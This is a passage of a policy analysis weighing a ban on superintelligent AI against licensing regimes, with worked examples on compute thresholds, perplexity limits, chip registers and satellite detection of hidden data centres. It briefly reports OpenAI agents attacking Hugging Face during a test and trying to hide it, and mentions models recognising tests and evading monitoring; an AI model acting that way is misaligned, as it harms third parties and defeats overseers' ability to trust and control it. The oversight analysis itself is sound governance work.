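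Supporters can also defend a vague definition. According to Resistbot's petition for the bill, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that laws routinely regulate categories that need experts to interpret their boundaries. He also argues that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. Courts do cope with words such as "reckless", and a company that isn't sure what a ban covers may avoid anything close to it. That caution could prevent a catastrophic system, but it could also prevent a better medical assistant. The difficulty of defining superintelligence therefore doesn't rule out a ban, but it pushes legislators towards a much broader one than the word suggests, which makes the ban's drawbacks more important.

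### If a rival keeps building

A national ban can also fail because other countries ignore it. When an open letter asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, Brookings argued that an American moratorium would have no force abroad, and that foreign companies and governments would gain the knowledge and jobs that America gave up. Marcus calls a permanent ban by the United States alone "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". President Trump similarly views AI as a race. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes him as saying that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

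Besides costing American companies business, a ban might not make Americans safer. If superintelligence is dangerous no matter who builds it, an American ban that let a foreign company build it first would leave Americans exposed to the same danger, with less influence over how the company handled it.

Sanders and Casar reply that their bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements, working with allies and using export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Export controls could slow a country that depends on American-designed chips, although China already makes some of its own. The controls might also make China less willing to sign an agreement. MIRI's treaty would instead encourage countries to join by letting members buy chips from one another.

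Whether rivals could agree depends a good deal on how dangerous they think the technology is. Suppose a government scores the present balance of power as 0, winning the race as +20, losing it as −20, and a catastrophe that ruins everybody as −200. If both countries build, neither gains an advantage. Suppose too that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if anyone builds, whether one country does or both do. The government's average results are:

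| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We stop | 0 | −56 |
| We build | −24 | −40 |

The government does best to stop if its rival stops and to build if its rival builds. Its choice therefore depends on whether it trusts the rival to stop, and a treaty with good inspections could supply that trust.

Now suppose the government thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 5%. Building while the rival stops scores +9 instead of −24, which is better than the 0 from a mutual halt. If the rival builds, building scores −10 and stopping scores −29. The government will therefore build whatever the rival does, even if inspectors prove that the rival has stopped.

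With these scores, stopping is the better choice when

*p* > (1 − *q*) / (10 × *q*)

where *p* is the chance that the rival really stops and *q* is the chance of catastrophe. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, the government needs to be only 40% confident in its rival. At 10%, it needs to be 90% confident. Below about 9%, no amount of confidence is enough. The scores are invented, and a government that feared losing more would demand more trust. But they show why supporters of a treaty put so much effort into persuading leaders of the danger as well as designing inspections.

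The rivalry argument is therefore strong against an American ban without an international agreement. MIRI accepts this, expecting an American pause alone to gain only about six months. The argument is much weaker against a treaty that both leading countries could verify, because critics would have to show that the checks would fail. Brookings thought in 2023 that violations would be "nearly impossible to detect" without a whistleblower. MIRI's plan for tracking chips is meant to address that objection.

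### The benefits a ban would delay

More capable AI could help researchers find drugs, doctors diagnose disease and forecasters predict the weather. Brookings argued that a moratorium would delay these benefits and others that nobody had yet foreseen. It singled out education and legal services, where cheap AI could help people who can't afford a tutor or a lawyer.

The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) focuses more on the economy. It cites a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, one of the largest private building programmes since the railways. It also argues that Sanders's plans conflict. He has proposed taking a 50% public stake in the leading AI companies and using AI profits to fund public benefits, but the more the government restricts those companies,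 the less money there will be to share.

However, the $10.3 trillion measures spending and is a poor guide to what the public would lose. Investors would put some of the money into other things. A ban on new frontier models would also leave much of the existing technology in use if legislators wrote the precursor rules more narrowly than the American ones.

Kapoor and his co-authors think that people and organisations, more than AI's abilities, will determine how quickly society changes. Even if AI discovers a drug overnight, the drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. If they're right, people might lose less from a pause in making models more capable than enthusiasts fear, because hospitals and courts would still be learning to use the models they had. But the researchers would prefer to speed up the slow parts, for example by asking whether computer simulations could make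 drug testing faster. They accept that slowing change can gain time, but object when protecting existing arrangements becomes a goal in itself, as in resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on AI legal advice. Both examples concern uses of AI, where lost benefits are easiest to see.

Supporters of a development ban can argue that it would be worthwhile even if it caused large losses. Suppose better AI would save a million lives a year and a ban delayed it by ten years, so that 10 million people died who would otherwise have been saved. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion. On a simple count of lives, the ban would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of that catastrophe by more than an eighth of one percentage point. Critics can accept this arithmetic and still reject the conclusion, because they doubt that a ban would reduce the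 danger at all. A ban that only moved the work to secret sites or less careful countries could even increase the danger.

A temporary ban has its own problems. Brookings expected people to disagree, as a six-month moratorium ran out, over whether to extend it, end it or replace it with different rules. Companies would find it hard to plan research or hire staff in the meantime. The American pause would last until the new department had written its rules, which would avoid a fight over a fixed date but leave companies unsure when it would end. Brookings also expected an immediate court challenge, partly because the constitutional right to free speech might protect the use of lawfully obtained data to train a model, an argument no court had tested.

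Widespread disobedience could do further damage by teaching people that they can ignore the law. America's prohibition of alcohol is the familiar example. Brookings thought it obvious that the government would not conduct Prohibition-style raids on companies suspected of secret training. It expected officials to ask companies and universities to certify their own compliance instead, which would burden honest laboratories more than dishonest ones. The comparison with alcohol fits a ban on everyday uses of AI better than a ban on frontier training, which few organisations could break. But it does fit the American possession clause, which could make offenders of a great many people who use downloaded models.

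### What the critics would do instead

One alternative is to regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. A bank that unlawfully refused loans to women would be liable whether it used a chatbot, a spreadsheet or a clerk. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), supporters of this approach say it lets developers experiment without burdensome licences or technical standards. Legislators wouldn't have to define superintelligence and could concentrate on harms that courts already understand.

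Use-based rules are weak against dangers that may arise before anyone has chosen a harmful use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, without any customer asking them to, and tried to hide it. A law against using AI for hacking would fit that case poorly, and it would be useless against a system that had escaped human control altogether. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves prefer to regulate large AI developers as companies, rather than regulate particular models or uses. Officials can identify a big company much more easily than they can tell whether a model has crossed some threshold of intelligence, and rules for the company could cover its internal tests.

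Liability is another option. If developers have to compensate the people they harm, they have a reason to find the cheapest way of preventing the harm, and the government doesn't have to tell them how. But this works only for damage that a company can afford. If a training run has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion. A company worth $200 billion can't lose more than it's worth, so its expected loss is only $2 billion. Compulsory insurance could help with medium-sized disasters, but no insurer could pay for the loss of civilisation.

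Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan emphasise resilience most, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They call it the most neglected defence against AI risks, and want it alongside efforts to make the models themselves safer. Suppose criminals attack hospital computers 1,000 times a year and succeed 10% of the time, and AI then lets them make 2,000 attempts. If hospitals fix software flaws faster and keep better backups, so that only 4% of attacks succeed, successful attacks fall from 100 to 80. These improvements protect patients even if the attackers use a foreign, stolen or banned model.

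That is the great advantage of resilience over prohibition, but it depends on society surviving the first disaster. A hospital can restore its files after an attack and learn from its mistakes, but a society that had permanently lost control to a superintelligent system could not recover. People who think such a system is possible and near will want to prevent it as well as prepare for lesser harms. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, and they plan to test for it regularly, which could give governments an early warning.

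Lighter measures have a better chance than a ban of becoming law in Washington. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that some members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, but any bill must get past a president who prefers light regulation.

Marcus wants something stricter than that. He is open to a pause, perhaps of several years, and objects mainly to a permanent ban that only Congress could undo. He favours wording by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, which would let developers build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems once they had convinced a capable independent authority that they could control them.

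## The case for a regulator that licenses and inspects

The authority in Aguirre's wording would in practice be a licensing regulator, which could also withdraw permission from a company that broke the conditions. Supporters of licensing doubt that legislators can write a rule today that will still separate safe models from dangerous ones in five years. A regulator could examine models as they appeared and tighten or relax the conditions as it learned more. Governments already control many useful but harmful industries this way, including factories that pollute rivers.

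### How an environmental agency controls a factory

The US Clean Water Act forbids discharging pollutants from a pipe into a river without a permit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national rules, and most states issue the permits under its supervision. In England, the Environment Agency issues permits for large factories, waste sites and discharges to water.

Suppose a chemical works wants to release waste water containing ammonia. It describes its process and treatment equipment to the agency, which grants a permit with a numerical limit, perhaps 5 milligrams of ammonia per litre. The agency can set that limit by working out how much ammonia the river can take before fish die, or by requiring the applicant to match what a well-run plant with good equipment achieves. The second method is more useful for AI because it works even if nobody knows how much harm a given amount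 of pollution does.

The works then measures its own discharge and sends the results to the agency. Under American water permits, it must also report a dangerous breach within 24 hours of learning about it. Falsifying the figures is a crime. Self-monitoring lets a small agency cover thousands of sites, because inspectors can visit some of them, take their own samples and compare the results with the operator's figures.

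Sanctions usually start with a warning or an order to fix the problem, and go up to fines and prosecution. The Environment Agency can suspend a permit if a site threatens serious pollution, or revoke it. Operators in England pay a charge when they apply and another every year. In the United States, large sources of air pollution pay fees meant to cover the cost of their permit scheme. An American water permit lasts for five years at most, after which the operator has to apply again. Most English permits have no end date, but the agency reviews them.

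Agencies don't always use these powers well, but each of them has a fairly obvious counterpart for AI:

| Part of the system | Factory | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Permission to discharge, with limits | Licence to train or release a model, with conditions |
| Self-monitoring | Samples of waste water | Tests of the model and reports of incidents |
| Inspection | Inspectors take their own samples | Inspectors on site run their own tests and check compute records |
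| Sanctions | Warning, order, fine, suspension | Warning, extra safeguards, fine, suspension of training or access |
| Fees | Application and annual charges | The same, perhaps higher for larger models |

### Why most proposals copy other regulators

Advocates of AI licensing have mostly borrowed these parts from other fields. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's former safety lead wants slow, careful planning and several layers of protection before a frontier model's release. Other proposals copy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), bank examiners or laboratories that handle dangerous germs. None of these proposals names an environmental agency as its model.

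Drug approval centres on a single product. A company needs the FDA's clearance before it first tests a drug in people, and after the trials the FDA decides whether the drug's benefits justify its risks. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but an AI developer may update a model every few months, and customers can connect the model to new tools the day after a regulator has tested it.

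Nuclear regulators oversee a small number of sites where one accident could be disastrous. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves a reactor's design before it runs and keeps inspectors permanently at each plant. Permanent inspectors would also suit a handful of frontier laboratories better than occasional visits. But nuclear engineers can calculate what will happen if a pump fails, and nobody can make an equivalent calculation for a large AI model.

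An environmental permit covers a continuing activity that always does some harm, and the agency can adjust the limits as equipment improves. This approach suits AI companies, which constantly change their models and whose products cause many small harms, such as fraud and bad advice. It suits catastrophic risks less well. An agency can learn from a spill because the river usually recovers, but recovery from an AI catastrophe may not be possible.

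### What would need a licence

ControlAI, the group behind the British bill, also has the most detailed licensing scheme. Its 2025 brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes giving legal powers to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body set up to study advanced AI. The institute would issue three kinds of licence.

A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer would have to show how it planned to reduce the risks, including how it would shut the model down if those risks became unacceptable.

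Data centres and cloud companies would need a compute licence if their chips could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, about what 100 H100s can do at full speed. They would have to track their hardware and know who their customers were. A site just under that limit would take about eight years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at realistic speeds, so anyone trying to avoid both licences would have to combine many small sites.

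Firms that built products on a licensed model would need an application licence. Approval would be automatic unless they made the model significantly more capable.

The brief also includes outright bans, even for models below the compute thresholds. Nobody could build AI that surpassed human intelligence in general tasks, or use AI systems to improve other AI systems. The second ban would affect ordinary work at the leading companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that AI has begun to automate more of the process of building AI. A security board could change the thresholds and order companies to shut models down.

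For the United States, ControlAI proposes a commission like the Securities and Exchange Commission, with members from both parties serving staggered terms. Fees from AI companies could pay for it, much as drug companies' fees help fund the FDA. Applicants would have to declare what their product was for and which industries would use it, so a company couldn't get a powerful general-purpose model approved by presenting it as a tool for one trade.

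The American superintelligence bill from Sanders and Casar would instead create a cabinet-level agency, advised by a board of AI experts. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and create a process for reviewing models. The sponsors' summary doesn't mention licences, but if developers had to pass a review before going ahead, they would in effect need one.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2026 proposal by Verma, Salha and three other student fellows at Dartmouth College, argues that companies and universities should be free to build whatever AI systems they like, but should need a certificate before releasing or using them. A new agency would sort systems by how much harm their use could do. Chatbots and writing assistants would mainly have to identify themselves to users and keep records. Systems that screen job applicants or set credit scores would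 face bias tests and a yearly independent audit. Systems for medical diagnosis, predictive policing and autonomous weapons would also need approval from a review board. The agency could suspend or recall any product, including low-risk ones.

This would work reasonably well for harms that depend on the setting, such as bias in a hiring tool, but it would be weak against harms that depend on the model. A general-purpose model that could help someone make a biological weapon might get only light checks if its developer sold it as a writing assistant. To address this, Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers having the US government's AI testing centre judge whether the model itself is safe to release.

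Two members of Congress have proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would license inspectors instead of developers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill. It would require an AI developer to hire a government-licensed verifier if the developer had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on development over three years. The verifier would have access to the company's full operations and records. Every six months, it would report to the company and the Commerce Department on whether the company's safety practices were adequate. Smaller frontier developers would need only an audit of whether they were following their own published rules. Companies could train models without prior approval, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend development or deployment if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

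King expects competition to produce good verifiers, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent one. But developers would choose their own verifiers and might prefer lenient ones. The main safeguard is that the Commerce Department could revoke the licence of a verifier that did biased or shoddy work. King also points out that a new venture could spend far more than $10 billion on research and still avoid the bill's strictest checks because it had not yet earned anything.

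These schemes all assume that outsiders can check what an AI company is doing. Martin and Kelly (2026) defend that assumption in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*. They argue that governments can restrict both development and deployment in ways that independent auditors can verify.

### Licensing without a licensing law

One argument for a regulator is that governments may start licensing AI without one. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreigner. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, according to War on the Rocks, a national security publication. Eighteen days later, the public regained access to Fable 5. War on the Rocks calls for Congress to replace such improvised orders with a review agency that has a standard process and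 proportionate remedies.

The Trump administration has since adopted a framework for frontier models that critics call licensing in practice. Conner (2026) explains in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration* that the administration had still not published the framework in October, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could use the framework against political enemies, and wants Congress to set clear requirements.

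The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) draws the opposite lesson, objecting that nobody knows what made the withheld models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. It also expects any agency that can veto releases to fall under the influence of politicians and the companies it regulates. Published standards and a right of appeal would answer part of this objection, but the regulator would still need to work out what "safe enough" means.

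The latest American arrangement is voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. These audits would provide some of the inspection in a licensing system, but there would be no licence to revoke if a company failed.

### One training run, from application to renewal

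Suppose a British company wants to train a model with 250 billion parameters on 20 trillion fragments of text. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes

6 × (2.5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The company's planned training run is three times ControlAI's threshold for a training licence and would take about 87 days on the 10,000 H100s it plans to rent. ControlAI leaves most of the licensing procedure open, but a regulator could fill the gaps by copying the procedure for environmental permits.

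To protect its own licence, the data centre's operator asks to see the company's training licence before switching on the chips. To get one, the company sends the regulator an estimate of the compute, a description of the data, and its plans for reducing risks and shutting the model down. The regulator grants the licence on the condition that the company uses no more than 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company must also test the model after each quarter of the run, report serious incidents within 24 hours, and keep the weights on named servers. It needs separate permission to publish the weights, because they can't be recalled afterwards.

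Training starts, and the company reports its first test results. An inspector uses the data centre's records to independently check how much computing was done. If the chips had run for 110 days instead of 87, they could have performed 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the company would have to explain the extra 8 × 10²⁴. It might have repeated some work after a crash or secretly trained something else.

Three quarters of the way through the run, the model does better on a hacking test than the licence allows. The regulator orders tighter security and has its own staff repeat the test. When they get the same result, the regulator suspends the run until the company has added safeguards. At £1.50 per chip per hour, 10,000 idle chips cost £360,000 a day, so a two-week suspension costs about £5 million, or about a sixth of the £31 million spent on computing for the whole run. A company facing such a loss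 would have good reason to take safety seriously from the start, but also to hide a bad result, so the regulator can't rely on the company's own tests. A team of 20 inspectors at £150,000 each would cost £3 million a year, which the regulator could recover through fees.

When the model is finished, the company tests it again and gets permission to sell access. A bank that uses the model to answer customers' questions gets an application licence automatically, but a security firm that retrains it to break into computers has to wait for a review.

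The licence should not last long. If training methods kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues report, another developer could match this model a year later with a third of the compute, or 10²⁵ FLOP, and would not need a training licence. After five years, the length of an American water permit, a developer would need only about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The regulator would have to lower its threshold regularly as well as review old licences.

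Suppose the company applies for renewal after a year. The regulator looks at what has gone wrong, retests the model with the latest tools and adds new conditions. It could also refuse, and the company would have to switch the model off, though that would work only if nobody else had a copy.

### What the regulator would measure

An inspector can measure the ammonia in a sample of a factory's wastewater, but AI has no discharge that is so simple to test. The same chemistry lesson could help a student or a poisoner, and a model might have a dangerous ability that never shows up in normal use.

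*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls this lack of a common measure a basic problem, because regulators can't set requirements without one. It proposes that American agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, modelled on the categories for nuclear sites and biological laboratories. More dangerous models would need stronger safeguards. The agencies would still have to decide how to place a model on the scale.

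Compute is the easiest thing to measure, but a compute threshold can quickly become too high. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less, in many cases far less, though some were the most capable of their time. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed this in December, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. King wants them to be able to do both, and to cover any model that scores high enough on tests of dangerous abilities.

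The AI Now Institute, a research group, criticised an earlier threshold for exempting every system in use, because it was just above the compute used for the largest existing model.

A regulator could use compute to determine who has to apply for a licence, even if compute is a poor guide to how dangerous the finished model is. English environmental rules use the size of power plants in a similar way. They sort plants by how much fuel they can burn, and apply stricter permits to those of 50 megawatts or more. Measurements of a plant's emissions then show whether it is complying with the rules for its size.

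Capability tests come closer to measuring the danger itself. A model might break into 12 of 40 practice networks in a test, but 24 if someone gives it better tools. A test can therefore prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. The model might also recognise the test and behave differently. And the results arrive only after at least some of the training, when a dangerous model may already exist.

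OpenAI has suggested a measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each fragment that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the model gave the next three fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, so on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely fragments. A better model has a lower perplexity. To compare companies' models fairly, a regulator would need to test them all on the same secret text and allow for differences in how they divide text into fragments.

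OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and pass each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI could become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Companies would agree to these limits voluntarily, but a regulator could write the same limits into a licence.

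Unlike compute, perplexity reflects better training methods as well as bigger training runs. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it a much better measure than compute alone, though not necessarily the right one.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees three problems with using perplexity as a limit. One is that it measures a model after the first stage of training, so it misses improvements from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward correct solutions.

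Models with similar loss can differ greatly in ability. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

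Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. Even honest companies might respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

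Kaplan's objections to using perplexity alone are convincing, but a regulator could still use it during the first stage of training to spot a model that was improving faster than its developer had predicted. The finished model would need capability tests. Where those tests were unreliable, the regulator could require the best known safeguards whatever the results, much as environmental agencies sometimes base limits on what good equipment can achieve.

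### Models that never leave the company

A regulator that licensed only releases would miss some of the most powerful models. Anthropic's recent charts include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model was significantly more capable than Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Under the Dartmouth proposal, Anthropic would have needed no certificate to train the November model, but it might have needed one to use the model for its own work, depending on whether the agency counted that as putting it to work in the real world.

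An unreleased model can still do damage. A thief could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could escape its restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. Its developer could also use it to build a more powerful successor. Requiring a license only for release might encourage secrecy. If approval took six months, a company could spend that time using its best model for research while the public, and possibly the regulator, knew little about it.

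A training licence avoids this problem because the regulator is involved before the model exists. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers could also see internal work. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes placing federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models during development. The Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories to oversee weapons production.

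Regular reports could also help. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers tell the government every quarter how much of their AI research they have automated and how well people are overseeing it, and report any important change within four business days. Factories report on their waste water in a similar way, but officials would find it harder to check how much research had been automated than to measure the ammonia in a water sample.

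Anthropic already publishes similar figures and a breakdown of its compute by type of work. It plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk teams'. A law would stop a company from withdrawing such access when the findings became embarrassing.

### Companies that never apply

Licensing works only if it is illegal to go ahead without a licence. The Clean Water Act, for example, can require permits because it forbids discharges without them. An AI licensing law would likewise have to forbid unlicensed training or release, so the regulator would have to find violators, just as the enforcer of a ban would. A company that never applied for a licence would send no test results, pay no fees and receive no routine inspections.

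Licensing does make the problem smaller, because most companies would have less reason to hide. Suppose a new model would be worth £500 million to a company, and the penalty for building it illegally is £200 million. Under a total ban, the company gains £500 million by cheating, so the penalty wouldn't deter it even if it was certain to be caught. Under a licensing system, it could build the model legally, and cheating would save only the cost of fees, safeguards and delays. If those came to £50 million, a 25% chance of paying the penalty would be enough to cancel the gain:

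25% × £200 million = £50 million

The advantage disappears if the regulator would refuse the licence. The company then gains the full £500 million by cheating, just as it would under a ban. Refusals would probably be most common for the most dangerous models. If MIRI is right that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a competent regulator would have to refuse every application to build one. Licensing would then allow ordinary frontier models but in effect ban superintelligence.

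ControlAI's compute licence is meant to catch developers who don't apply for a licence. A secret project would need either its own chips or a data centre willing to risk its licence, and the regulator could look for both.

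## Can forbidden AI development be found?

An authority's chance of finding a secret AI project depends mainly on how many chips the project uses. Analysts with satellite photographs can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't reliably spot one with 1,000, which a developer could use to exceed MIRI's proposed limit in about a month. To find the smaller site, the authority would have to trace the chips from their factory or hear from someone who knew about the project.

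Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reach roughly this conclusion in *How to Catch a GPU*, after comparing eight proposals for checking compliance with an international agreement. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with human extinction, and have these doubts even though they consider hardware controls a promising way to enforce a treaty. They divide the enforcer's work into keeping monitored sites within the rules, making sure new chips go only to those sites, and finding undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, because it gets much harder as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

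### Chips the authority knows about

Inspectors at a monitored site can switch off the power as a last resort. A lower compute limit would bring more sites under the rules and cost more to enforce, but it wouldn't by itself let anyone evade detection, because inspectors would still be monitoring every chip.

New chips are fairly manageable while so few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories to become more practical if simpler chips become good enough for a forbidden project. Even then, a chip factory would be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

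Checking chips on a register takes surprisingly little work. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest a method for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. It could pick serial numbers at random and give the owner a day or two to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy. If a share *f* of the owner's chips is missing and the agency asks for *n* of them, the chance that it asks for at least one missing chip is

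1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of a site's chips are missing, 60 requests give the agency a 95% chance of discovering the loss, whether the site should have 5,000 chips or 500,000. If only 1% are missing, 60 requests give a 45% chance, and the agency would need about 300 to reach 95%.

Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a swapped serial number, and some foreign governments might not help compile the register. The bigger limitation is that nobody can request a chip that isn't on the register.

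### Chips that nobody has declared

If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search for undeclared chips only once, when the agreement began. That search would be enormous. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million chips, using figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. This figure is probably in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI describes a correction of about a million H100-equivalents as 5% of its total.

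Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million (78%) to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has traced only about 15% of the total to specific buildings, although it was looking for large sites and couldn't demand records. A government could locate considerably more.

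Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million missing chips as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But a million chips in one place would be hard to hide, and they could instead be split into 1,000 clusters of 1,000.

The search for hidden chips would still be necessary as the chips got old. Companies often replace chips within a few years because better ones come out, but a cheat could keep using the old ones. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would lose about 22 in five years.

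Delay makes forbidden AI development harder to find. Epoch AI estimated in October that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. If the total stock grew at that pace and the untraceable share stayed the same, a million untraceable H100-equivalents would become two million by next summer.

### What satellites can see

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually sits outside, where a satellite can photograph it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs a row of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its computers fit in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with several is unusual.

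A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

The evidence for putting the dividing line at 10 MW is thin. It comes from one analysis of public images by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose classifier found every site above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses don't prove much, since a method that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

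Analysts also have to distinguish AI sites from other facilities that resemble them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Electricity records would help, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power day and night. At 0.1 MW, millions of business customers in the United States alone might look similar.

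Random inspections would be unlikely to find a hidden site among thousands of candidate buildings. Suppose the site is one of 10,000 buildings of about the right size, and inspectors visit 200 of them a year. They have a 2% chance of reaching it within a year, and less than a 0.2% chance in any particular month. They need something to narrow the list, such as a sales record or a tip.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. The best time to look may be during construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that somebody could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but that the building work would probably be visible to satellites. Finding the site afterwards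 would be much harder, though anyone evading a ban would have easier options on land.

### How long a hidden site would need

If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, 1,000 of them would take about 29 days to complete a run at MIRI's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen chips, the number MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, would take about five years. The table also gives times for 10²⁶ FLOP.

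| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible by satellite? | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes, and hard to hide | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Probably not | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 9½ months | 79 years |

A site just too small for satellites to identify, with slightly under 10,000 H100-equivalents, could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Satellites alone could therefore enforce a limit of roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit. Two of the other proposals Koopmanschap and Barten examined set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same site would take about eight years to reach. Those limits would be much easier to enforce, but they would allow models larger than many of today's best.

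Better training methods would gradually take away that advantage. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, which amounts to a 27-fold reduction after three years. At that rate, a model that would take 16 chips five years to train today would take the same chips 67 days if training started three years from now.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the compute needed falls. If it only halved each year, the 16 chips would take about 226 days. But the threefold figure dates from 2025 and may be too low, because METR estimates that Anthropic's overall progress has doubled in speed since then. If training methods were improving at twice the old rate (ninefold a year), the 16 chips would take two and a half days.

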